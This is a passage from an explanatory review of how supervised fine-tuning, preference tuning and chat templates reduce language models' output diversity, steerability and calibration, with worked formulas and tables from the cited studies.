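SFT can narrow the range of a model's outputs even if no preference tuning follows. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) fine-tuned several models on standard collections of instructions and answers, including three models with only base training (OLMo 2 13B, Mistral 12B and Pythia 12B). They then had the models continue stories, follow short creative instructions and answer open-ended prompts. The models' outputs were less varied after SFT.

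This is clearer evidence about SFT than a commercial chat model could provide, because the three models had no earlier post-training that could have affected the result. But the answers in Alpaca, one of the two general collections, came from text-davinci-003, an RLHF model, so a model fine-tuned on them could have learned some of its narrowness from the data.

Klypa and Cherednichenko propose two causes. A model may learn the common patterns in a small dataset and ignore the rare ones, and it may forget some of the variety it learned from its base training. The usual SFT loss for each token is

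loss = −log(probability of the token in the example)

If an example continues "My dog is called" with "Max", any increase in the probability of "Max" lowers the loss, so training on it makes "Max" more likely and every other name less likely. Examples with other names would correct this, but a dataset of a few tens of thousands of answers contains few examples of most kinds of choice.

To test the explanation, they changed the loss. Their version puts less weight on tokens that the model already predicts well, so that rare patterns count for more, and it also limits how far the model has to push its probabilities toward certainty. The weight is

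weight = (1 − p)^γ − γ × p × (1 − p)^(γ−1) × log p

where p is the probability the model gives to the token in the example, and γ controls how strongly the weight favors tokens the model finds less likely. With γ = 2, a token at 90 percent has a weight of about 0.03 and a token at 30 percent has a weight of about 1. The new loss made the models' outputs more diverse while keeping their quality high. This supports the view that ordinary SFT neglects rare patterns and erases earlier ones, but because the new loss addresses both problems at once, the improvement doesn't show how much each contributes.

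However, SFT does not always reduce diversity. When Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers, the models' variety moved closer to that of humans, rising in models that started below the human level and falling in those that started above it.

### Chat templates

Post-training also teaches a model to recognize a chat template, the markers that show where a user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found that the template can make answers more alike. They asked a model for a random piece of news 1,024 times. The headlines covered sports, health, politics and other subjects when the request was plain, but were overwhelmingly about science when it used the full chat template.

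The researchers repeated the comparison with five tuned models on nine tasks, leaving each model's weights unchanged. The plain request produced more diverse output than the template in 41 of the 45 model-task combinations. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, embedding diversity on one set of short stories was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it.

One of the five models was the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, which has had no preference tuning. Its diversity on the same stories rose from 0.39 with the template to 0.56 without it. So a model can learn from SFT alone to give less diverse answers when a template is present.

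Yun and colleagues then removed the template piece by piece. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones increased diversity only a little. Replacing them with the plain words "user" and "assistant" increased it more, but a request with no template still gave the most varied output. A template also reduced next-token entropy early in an answer, which suggests that the model settles on a direction, such as writing a headline about science, within the first few words.

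The template's effect on diversity comes from training, because its markers mean nothing to a model until training gives them a role. The effect shows that some of the narrowing depends on the prompt being formatted as a chat. Comparisons with base models usually give the base model a plain prompt and the tuned model its template, so the reported difference combines the effects of changing the weights and changing the prompt.

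The diversity scores do not measure quality, though. Leaving out the template puts a tuned model in conditions it was not trained for, and some of the extra variety may come from answers that ignore the request. In a separate experiment, Yun and colleagues found that using the same format in training and testing mattered for mathematics and for following exact instructions, but made little difference to factual recall.

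### Raters' preference for typical text

If people prefer conventional answers, preference tuning will teach a model to give them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that this is a major cause of mode collapse. Research in cognitive psychology has found that people tend to favor what is familiar, and Zhang and colleagues report the same tendency, which they call typicality bias, in preference datasets. According to Skobelev and colleagues' summary of the evidence, annotators tend to prefer the answer to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct. Collecting more judgments won't remove the bias, because a reward model that learned the annotators' preferences perfectly would learn this one too.

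A little mathematics shows how such a bias could reduce variety. Suppose that raters add a bonus to each answer's reward equal to α × log(starting probability), where α measures how much they like typical text. With this bonus, the ideal solution from the first section becomes

new probability = (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality / β) / Z

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature, except that it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens. In the earlier example of three dog names, Max starts at 60 percent, Bella at 30 and Biscuit at 10. If raters consider all three equally good but favor more familiar names, Max rises to 78 percent and Biscuit falls to 2 when α equals β. When α is four times β, Max rises to 97 percent.

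It is easier to show that raters are biased toward familiar answers than to show how much this bias reduces diversity. The bias can't explain diversity lost during SFT, which uses no comparisons. It also isn't an obvious explanation for the DPO results in Olmo 3, where the developers mostly decided in advance to prefer the stronger model's answer. Raters didn't choose the preferred answers in those pairs, although the stronger model may write more typical text. The bias is more likely to matter for assistants trained on many human judgments.

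### How the objective turns small differences into near certainty

Preference tuning could reduce diversity even if raters had no bias toward typical text. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They start from the ideal solution to the usual objective and compare the probabilities of two answers. The constant Z cancels, which leaves

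P(A) / P(B) = (starting P(A) / starting P(B)) × exp((reward of A − reward of B) / β)

The difference in rewards is in the exponent, so a small difference can have a huge effect when the penalty strength β is low.

Suppose two answers, A and B, start at 50 percent each, A's reward is 0.1 higher, and the penalty strength β is 0.02, the value Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT. Then 0.1 / 0.02 = 5, and exp(5) is about 148. The ideal model gives A 148 times the probability of B, or 99.3 percent against 0.7 percent. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of β.

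| Penalty strength β | Probability of the better answer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 88% |
| 0.02 | 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.1 means that raters would choose A about 52.5 percent of the time. Raters are almost evenly split, yet the ideal model gives A nearly every time. If the gap comes from a small error in the reward model, and B is really as good as A, the ideal model will still almost never give B.

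The KL penalty works against the collapse, though the paper's title might give the impression that it causes it. Without the penalty, a model would earn the highest average reward by giving A every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, and describes the penalty as something developers must tune carefully to hold that pressure back.

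By contrast, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It uses the same formula as GX-Chen and colleagues, and the mathematics of the two papers is compatible. The proof shows that no answer's probability falls to zero if the starting model gave every answer some chance. In the example, B keeps a probability of 0.7 percent, so someone who samples 16 answers has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition, but for most users it would.

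### When two answers earn the same reward

The objective has a different problem when answers receive equal rewards. Whatever the penalty strength, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the starting model, as it did for Max and Biscuit in the first section. In RLVR, correct answers usually all receive the same reward, so any narrowness that SFT has left among them will remain.

Actual RLVR may shift the ratio toward solutions that are already common. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) studies a simplified model of training with no KL penalty, in which every correct solution earns the same reward. A model could spread its answers over all the correct solutions without losing any reward, but the learning process favors the ones it already uses often. Those solutions come up more in its attempts, so training reinforces them more, and in the long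 run the most common correct solution takes over. This could help explain why the Instruct version of Olmo 3 became much more uniform on GSM8K during its final stage. However, the simplified model leaves out many features of real training, and the Think line did not show the same fall in diversity.

GX-Chen and colleagues used their formula to design a remedy. Two answers end up equally likely if the rarer one receives extra reward of

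bonus = β × log(starting probability of the common answer / starting probability of the rare answer)

If the common answer starts out nine times as likely as the rare one and β is 0.02, the bonus is only about 0.04. Only answers that are already good enough get the bonus, so training doesn't encourage rare bad ones. In experiments with language models and with models that design molecules, the bonus increased diversity without lowering quality. These experiments are better evidence than the formula alone, because they show that a small change to the rewards was enough to change how varied the outputs were.

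The formula describes an ideal that real training may never reach. When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty in their summarization experiment, diversity fell, although the formula implies it should rise. DPO has the same ideal solution as RLHF, but its effect on diversity in the two Olmo 3 lines ranged from slight to substantial. The objective makes a loss of diversity likely when the penalty is weak and rewards differ, but it doesn't determine how large the loss will be. It also doesn't apply to SFT, which has neither a reward nor a KL penalty.

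### Where Elias the lighthouse keeper came from

These causes are general, but a researcher with access to a model's training data can look for the source of a particular habit. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four current models to write a story, using five slightly different wordings and no other instructions. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think. Of the 20,000 resulting stories, 88 percent contained at least one of just 11 words. Half mentioned a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character named Elias.

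The models did not get this habit by copying how often names appear in published fiction. "Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words in their stories, compared with 2.7 in a collection of 2,700 recent novels. The name was also rare in the web pages used for Olmo 3's base training.

Olmo 3's post-training data is public too, so Hamilton and Mimno searched it for stories. They found 78,958, of which 3,053 contained one of the 11 words. The proportion was higher in the later stages:

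| Stage | Stories in the data | Share with one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO (preferred answers only) | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

This pattern fits the idea that preference tuning and reinforcement learning strengthened the habit. The formula from GX-Chen and colleagues shows how a small share of stories could grow so much. If 3 percent of a model's stories were about lighthouses and those stories scored 0.1 higher than all the others, with β = 0.02 the ideal model would write about lighthouses 82 percent of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured how these stories scored.

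The tracing identifies likely sources of the habit but doesn't prove that they caused it. Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain the model without the 3,053 stories, and they acknowledge that the words' frequency in the data can't by itself explain their frequency in the output. They suggest that post-training may steer models away from the data's many stories with copyrighted characters or adult content and toward bland ones that seem safe. The prompts may also matter. Many stories in the data are fan fiction about particular characters, so a lighthouse keeper could be far more common among the examples that answer a request for a story with no further details. The tracing covers only Olmo 3 because the other three companies have not published their data.

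Deleting the lighthouse stories might also just lead a model to overuse another kind of story. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tried something similar with prompts, telling 20 models not to use 20 overused names. Llama 3.3 70B then named 78 characters Zorvath in about 200 stories. Across all the models, though, the chance that two characters shared a name fell from 7.3 percent to about 2 percent, so the ban reduced repetition overall even though it moved some of it to new names.

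## Can the missing variety and viewpoints still be drawn out by asking?

When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned 20 overused names, the models produced others without any retraining. A model's default outputs can therefore be much less varied than the outputs it is able to produce, and "RLHF kills diversity" may be a claim about either. A chatbot that suggests a meat dish to everyone has a narrow default, but the problem is worse if it still suggests meat after a user says she is vegan.

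Dierking and colleagues call the first problem default collapse, which means that a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the prompt doesn't call for a particular one. The second problem is a loss of steerability, the ability to take a different perspective when told to.

### Training a model toward one side

To measure both, the researchers used CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas that GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. One is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, which reflect opposite attitudes to uncertainty. The set covers six cultural dimensions with two sides each, so they trained 12 copies of a model, each to favor a different side.

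They then tested every copy on new questions in three ways. They asked the question neutrally, told the model to answer according to one side and then the other, and asked it which answer expressed a given side. A model passed the second or third test on a question only if it got both sides right. The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1, first after SFT toward one side and then after a further round of training described below.

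| Test | Before training | After SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side when asked neutrally | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes which answer fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

After SFT, the model chose the trained side almost every time, even when told to take the other. The results were nearly the same on questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training. This kind of loss can therefore result from SFT alone, without preference tuning.

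Preference tuning can also reduce steerability. The researchers applied DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI had already post-trained, and varied the penalty strength β (converted here from their inverse scale). The variety in the model's default answers collapsed almost completely at every setting. The model still passed the steering and recognition tests on more than 80 percent of questions with a strong penalty (β = 2), but on fewer than 25 percent with a weak one (β = 0.05).

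For RLHF on Llama 3.1, weakening the penalty also moved the default further. The model picked the trained side 52 percent of the time at β = 0.2, about the rate expected without training, then 69 percent at 0.05 and 90 percent at 0.02. Steerability on the multiple-choice questions fell faster with a weaker penalty. These scores are less reliable than the SFT ones because they compare the probabilities of the letters A and B, and the RLHF models on average gave those two letters less than half of the total probability.

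Disagreement among raters did little to keep the models from favoring one side. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the preference labels, the reward model still favored the majority's side on most questions. With the weakest penalty, the resulting models picked the trained side 93 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent when the labels were unanimous. Flipping 45 percent of the labels reduced this to 70 percent.

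### The loss is smaller when models answer in their own words

All of this training used multiple-choice questions or their answer options. Dierking and colleagues also let the models write freely and had an AI judge rate each answer from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the requested side. When told to take the side it would be trained against, Llama 3.1 scored 6.28 before training. After SFT it scored 5.12, so it could still argue for that side on average, even though it almost never picked the opposing option.

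A weaker KL penalty made the models less steerable on multiple-choice questions but not in free text. RLHF reduced steerability in free text at every penalty strength, but steerability was lowest with fairly strong penalties (4.31 at β = 0.1) and higher with the weakest (5.38 at β = 0.001). Training length had a larger effect on free-text steerability than the penalty did.

The last column of the table shows the SFT models after an attempted repair, in which the researchers trained them only to recognize which answer fits which side, never to follow an instruction to take a side. Steerability returned after a small number of updates, and the trained default mostly stayed in place. This fast recovery suggests that SFT had not erased what the models needed for steering. But the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the gain may come from that similarity. The repaired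 models also beat the original on both tests, so they must have learned something new. The repair was also uneven. One of the 12 models went back to picking its trained side only 35 percent of the time, and another mostly wrote malformed answers when asked to respond freely.

Steerability can fall while recognition rises. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 toward the majority views of very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans on Pew survey questions. Steerability fell from 46 to 31 percent, while recognition rose from 13 to 33 percent.

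The main limitation of all these results is that the training was deliberately one-sided. Commercial post-training includes many requests to adopt a role, a tone or an argument, which probably helps to preserve steerability. However, Dierking and colleagues cite a study by Taylor Sorensen and others in which released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models on a broad set of tasks, though that comparison covers all of post-training.

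### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Users can request a viewpoint by name, but variety is harder to request because a user who wants an unexpected joke can't say which one. Zhang and colleagues, who attribute mode collapse largely to raters' preference for typical text, proposed a prompting method called verbalized sampling. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of writing "Tell me a joke about coffee."

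They reason that even a collapsed model gives the most likely response to whatever it is asked. When asked for a joke, it gives one particular joke, but when asked for a set of jokes with probabilities, it gives a set, and sets of jokes usually contain different ones.

The test covered commercial and open models, with 30 outputs per prompt from each method. The table shows embedding diversity as a percentage, averaged over the models. The middle column matters because asking for a plain list, without probabilities, might be enough to raise diversity.

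| Task | One answer per request | Plain list of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for a list accounts for most of the gain, from about 60 percent for stories to almost 90 percent for jokes. When a model writes a list, the earlier jokes are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them, which it can't do across separate requests. Adding probabilities made more difference when people judged the results. On a four-point scale, raters scored the difference between pairs of stories at 2.74 with single requests, 2.76 with plain lists and 3.06 with lists with probabilities. An AI judge rated the stories slightly worse with probabilities than with single requests (56.5 against 59.3).

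The effect is easiest to see when the possible answers are known. When asked 100 times to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet gave California 95 times and only one other state. With verbalized sampling, which asks for a list of answers with their probabilities, it gave 20 states, and California came up five times. Across 40 such questions, models gave an average of 10 percent of the correct answers when asked for one at a time, 64 percent when asked for a plain list, and 67 percent with verbalized sampling.

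Some of the recovered variety was useful as training data. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 competition mathematics problems by each method, then fine-tuned small models on the problems with another model's solutions. One of these, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, averaged 40.7 percent on three mathematics tests before fine-tuning. Its average fell to 34.5 percent after training on problems written one at a time, but rose to 42.1 percent with problems from plain lists and 45.5 percent with problems from verbalized sampling.

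They also measured diversity across the training stages of Tülu 3 70B. The base model scored 22.5 percent. After DPO, ordinary requests scored 5.3 percent and verbalized sampling scored about 15 percent. Changing the prompt therefore recovered a little over half of the diversity lost since base training. Some of the rest may have come from poor outputs by the base model.

Later papers have found less benefit in asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) left verbalized sampling out of its main experiments because it did about the same as a plain request for all possible answers, or worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.8 percent of the possible answers and the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 77.6 percent. Most of that gap came from where the instruction was placed. The plain request's coverage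 fell to 76.3 percent when it was moved from the user's message to the system prompt, where the original method puts its instruction. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) found that verbalized sampling reduced stories to single sentences unless the prompt also set a length, as Zhang and colleagues' own prompt had done.

### Describing a distribution without being able to sample from it

A list produces variety within one response, but some uses need it across separate responses, such as when researchers have a model play hundreds of survey respondents one at a time. Jang, Kim and Lee (July 2026) tested whether models can do this in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked GPT-4o to choose A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, giving one choice per request. It chose A in all 200 requests. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead,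 it gave the correct percentages.

They measured the error as total variation distance,

distance = ½ × Σ |target share − observed share|

which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two have nothing in common. Always choosing A when the target is 70/30 gives ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. Across five targets, eight prompts that asked for one choice at a time had average distances between 0.43 and 0.52. The prompts included examples, feedback about the bias and instructions for working through a sampling procedure. Reasoning step by step helped only a little, just as suppressing written reasoning had not reliably restored variety in Olmo 3. The two prompts that asked for the whole distribution, either as a list of examples or as probabilities, both had a distance of 0.03.

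Raising the temperature can't fix this either. On some targets, GPT-4o's most likely answer was more than exp(14), or about 1.2 million, times as likely as the next. Reducing those odds to 70:30 would require a temperature of 14 / ln(70/30), or about 17, but OpenAI's service allows no more than 2.

The test with stated targets is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because the model could describe the distribution by repeating the prompt. The survey test is better evidence. Jang and colleagues took 100 of the opinion questions that Santurkar and colleagues had assembled from Pew surveys, and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different people. The distance from the real responses was 0.46. In repeated trials, 57 percent of the simulated people gave the same answer to a question all 50 times. When GPT-4o instead estimated how Americans would respond, the distance was 0.22. Shuffling the answer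 options and rewording the question between requests reduced the error of the simulated people to 0.36, so changing the prompt recovered some of the variety even in this test.

An error of 0.22 is still large, and a model's description can be consistent but wrong. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models for the probability that travelers would choose each of 300 airports. Each model's top-ranked airports settled quickly over repeated requests, but they differed between models, and even Llama models of different sizes rarely had the same top five. At most one of these conflicting descriptions can match how people really travel.

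Post-training made the sampling problem worse. Jang and colleagues compared three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. The average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. Mistral's developers describe its post-training as SFT without RLHF, so preference tuning can't be the only cause. In OLMo 2, the distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. SFT and DPO added about the same amount, although DPO started from the SFT model.

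Extra training alone isn't enough to cause the problem. A version of Qwen2.5 given trillions more tokens of base training, mostly code, sampled slightly better than the original base model. Jang and colleagues also increased the weight changes that SFT had made to OLMo 2 by a quarter, which raised the distance from 0.317 to 0.410. This is good evidence that SFT itself caused part of the problem.

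### Which losses are changed defaults?

The narrow range of jokes, stories and states looks mostly like a changed default, since asking for a list brings back much of the variety. For viewpoints, the answer depends on how strong the training was. The DPO models with a strong penalty could still be steered away from their new default. Prompting could no longer get the SFT models to choose the other side's answer, though a little retraining restored that ability.

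Random choice across separate requests is the clearest case of lost ability. None of the eight prompts restored it for the stated targets. The base models were better at it, though they weren't reliable. Both SFT and preference tuning contributed to this loss.

Software can work around the missing variety by asking the model for several candidates with probabilities, then choosing among them at random. Zhang and colleagues tested this in simulated conversations in which one person asks another to donate to charity. They compared the shares of simulated and real donations that fell at or below each amount, and measured the largest gap between them on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap fell from 0.39 with ordinary requests to 0.25 when a program picked each reply according to the model's stated probabilities. Picking at random from a list whose length the model had chosen reduced it further, to 0.20,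 so the stated probabilities may not explain the improvement.

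## Does preference tuning make models' confidence unreliable?

A program that picks among a model's answers by their stated probabilities, or a doctor who double-checks only the answers a model seems unsure about, relies on the model's confidence matching its accuracy. People often say that RLHF makes a model's confidence useless for these purposes, usually citing a pair of charts that OpenAI published with GPT-4. The charts do show that confidence matched accuracy less closely after training, but they compare GPT-4 before and after all of its post-training, so they don't isolate the effect of RLHF. Later studies have reached different conclusions about which stage is responsible.

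### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right about 80 percent of the time when it is 80 percent confident. A model that is right less often than that is overconfident, and one that is right more often is underconfident.

Researchers usually summarize calibration as a single number, the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into groups by confidence, often ten groups, and calculate

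expected calibration error = Σ (share of all answers in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90 percent confidence and gets 70 right, then gives 100 answers with 60 percent confidence and gets 60 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first group and zero in the second. Each group holds half of the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

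A low calibration error doesn't mean that a model is useful. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions, with 25 percent confidence every time, has an error of zero. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, got this result when they trained a model only to lower its calibration error. The error fell almost to zero, but the model got only 25 percent of the questions right. Combining subjects can also hide miscalibration. If a model is 90 percent confident about both medicine and geography, but is right 80 percent of the time on medicine and 100 percent on geography, the overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out.

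Researchers calculate the error in different ways, so it is safer to compare errors within a study than between studies. Some count only the option a model ranks first, while others count every option, and they also draw the groups differently.

### Three kinds of confidence

The simplest kind of confidence to measure is the probability of an answer token. For a multiple-choice question, researchers read off the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as its next token. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) also used a variant called P(True), in which researchers show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read off the probability of "true".

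Token probabilities are less useful when a model answers in its own words, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" split the probability of one answer among them. Researchers can instead ask the same question many times, group the answers by meaning, and treat the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. This measure depends on how they word the question. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that dividing a fixed number of samples among several paraphrases of a question made the variation in answers a better guide to which ones were right.

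The third kind is stated confidence, such as "I'm 80 percent sure". It is the only one that most users ever see.

These three measures of confidence can differ for the same question. A model could put 99 percent of its probability on the letter B, give the matching answer in 70 of 100 free-text replies, and write that it is 80 percent sure. If training makes one measure unreliable, the other two may still be reliable.

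### GPT-4 and the temperature repair

The GPT-4 charts are based on token probabilities. OpenAI grouped the answer options from a subset of the multiple-choice test MMLU by the probability GPT-4 gave them, then plotted how often the options in each group were correct. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the finished model's did not, although the two did about equally well on exams.

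OpenAI attributed the drop in calibration to "the post-training process", which may have included more than RLHF. Later papers often overlook this distinction. Xiao and colleagues, for example, cite OpenAI's charts as the first observation that models tuned on preferences become poorly calibrated.

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had seen something similar the year before. Their largest base models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, at least when the prompt listed the options with letters. (Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made even the largest model noticeably worse.) Models tuned with RLHF looked very poorly calibrated on the same kind of test, but raising the temperature to 2.5 removed most of the problem on three evaluations.

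To see why this can work, take a question with two options, where the model's internal score for A is higher than its score for B by some gap. The probability of A is

P(A) = 1 / [1 + exp(−gap / temperature)]

With a gap of 2, the model is 88 percent confident in A at a temperature of 1 and 69 percent confident at 2.5. If it gets 69 percent of such questions right, the higher temperature makes it perfectly calibrated on them. A still has the higher probability, so the model's top answers and accuracy don't change.

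Choosing a temperature to reduce calibration error in this way is called temperature scaling. A single temperature can restore all the original gaps only if tuning stretched them by about the same factor. Suppose tuning stretched one gap from 0.8 to 2 and another from 1.6 to 4. Dividing by 2.5 restores both. If tuning had stretched the second gap to 8 instead, dividing by 2.5 would leave the model 96 percent confident where it used to be 83 percent.

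Raising the temperature did little to make text-davinci-002's prose less repetitive, because it made senseless words more likely along with sensible ones. Raising it works much better for multiple-choice questions, which have no senseless options.

Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive RL training might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't fix. The experiment is still some of the best evidence that preference tuning itself can cause overconfidence. They trained their RLHF models as Bai and colleagues had, without SFT on written demonstrations, so SFT of that kind can't have been the cause. Adjusting the temperature worked, which also suggests that the tuned models still had most of the information about which answers were doubtful.

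### The gap in newer models

Base and post-trained models still differ in calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, June 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, testing the post-trained versions with both a plain prompt and the chat template. The table shows the calibration error of the token probabilities.

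| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The error rose by 0.13 on average with a plain prompt, and by another 0.03 with the chat template. Most of the increase therefore came from the changed weights rather than the chat format. Accuracy improved by about 5 percentage points overall, even though the models' confidence became a less reliable guide to whether their answers were correct.

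Gemma 3 4B got 58 percent of the questions right and had an error of 0.42. That is about what we would expect from a model that was nearly 100 percent confident in every answer. (The paper describes its errors as covering all four options, but an error this large only makes sense if it counts the top answer alone.)

In each family, the larger model had a smaller error after post-training than the smaller one. But Qwen and Gemma models of similar sizes had very different errors, so the developers' training recipes evidently matter as well as size. Because the comparison covers each recipe as a whole, it can't show how much of the damage came from preference tuning.

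### SFT or preference tuning?

Two studies have compared the stages directly, with opposite results.

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned one copy of the base model LLaMA 7B on Alpaca, a set of answers written by an OpenAI model, and another on volunteer-written conversations from the OpenAssistant project. They then applied RLHF, using PPO, to the Alpaca version. They trained the reward model on GPT-4's rankings of answers from GPT-4 itself and two other models.

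Token probabilities were tested on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, the first token of a name in a Wikipedia article, and the correct letter on MMLU. SFT generally made calibration worse, and training on Alpaca data did more harm than training on OpenAssistant data. Further passes through the same SFT data usually made calibration worse still. RLHF caused no significant further damage, however long it went on.

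Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured agreement among repeated answers instead. They asked each question 50 times, used another language model to group free-text answers by meaning, and compared the largest group's share of the answers with how often that group was right. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with half a billion to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models often weren't, and were usually overconfident.

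To see which stage was responsible, they compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, Zephyr after SFT alone, and Zephyr after both SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Zhu and colleagues | Nakkiran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | LLaMA 7B | Mistral 7B |
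| SFT data | Alpaca or OpenAssistant | Zephyr's conversations |
| Preference tuning | PPO | DPO |
| Kind of confidence | Token probability | Agreement among 50 answers |
| Stage that did more damage | SFT | DPO |

Differences in SFT data could explain part of the disagreement, since changing the data changed the result within the first study. After one pass through the OpenAssistant data, LLaMA was better calibrated on MMLU than before fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca harmed calibration more because its examples are so alike. An OpenAI model generated them from only 175 starting tasks, and Alpaca's answers formed tighter clusters than OpenAssistant's when the researchers mapped them by meaning. This explanation is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in other ways.

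A more serious problem with the PPO result is that Zhu and colleagues trained the PPO model with LoRA but compared it with an SFT model whose weights they had trained in full. LoRA, which they used to save computing power, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They had already found that it protects calibration during SFT, where the calibration error often changed by only about 0.001 as training continued. LoRA may have protected calibration during PPO too, making PPO look harmless. The PPO run also started from their worst-calibrated SFT model, which left less room for further damage.

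It also matters which kind of confidence a study measures. SFT could change how much probability a model gives to the letter B on a multiple-choice question without changing how often it gives the corresponding answer in a sentence. One of the three tests in the first study was predicting ordinary text, which an assistant rarely has to do. Some loss of calibration on that test would not be surprising after training on chat replies, and most users would never notice it.

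The results don't really contradict each other, because SFT made token probabilities less reliable in one model, while DPO made agreement among answers less reliable in another. Together with the results from Anthropic's RLHF models, they suggest that either stage can make a model overconfident. To find out which stage usually adds more overconfidence, someone would have to train all the weights in every stage, for several families of models, and measure all three kinds of confidence after each stage.

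### Why predicting text encourages calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues also have a theory about why base models are calibrated. It starts from the loss used in base training and SFT, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct text.

Take all the questions on which a model is 70 percent confident, and suppose that it is right on only 60 percent of them. If we treat each answer as simply right or wrong and let p be the model's confidence, the average loss is

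loss = −0.6 × log(p) − 0.4 × log(1 − p)

Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.696 at p = 0.7 and 0.673 at p = 0.6, its minimum. A loss that is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies is called a proper scoring rule, or proper loss. With such a loss, an overconfident model can always improve its score by becoming less confident.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a language model is perfectly calibrated in the answers it writes if and only if its loss can't be reduced by a certain simple kind of adjustment, such as "whenever you are 70 percent confident in your top answer, make all the ways of phrasing it a little less likely". They then assume, without proof, that base training makes all the improvements that are easy to learn. This seems reasonable, since developers train base models on huge amounts of text and watch the loss closely.

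The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can estimate its confidence before it starts writing. Otherwise it would have no basis for making the first word of its answer more or less likely. To test this, the researchers trained small LoRA adapters to predict the distribution of a model's own answers to GSM8K's school math problems. The models that could learn this easily were also the well-calibrated ones.

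Rewards work differently. Suppose that A is the right answer 60 percent of the time and B is right the other 40 percent, and that a model earns 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. If it picks A with probability p, its average reward is

reward = 0.6 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2 × p

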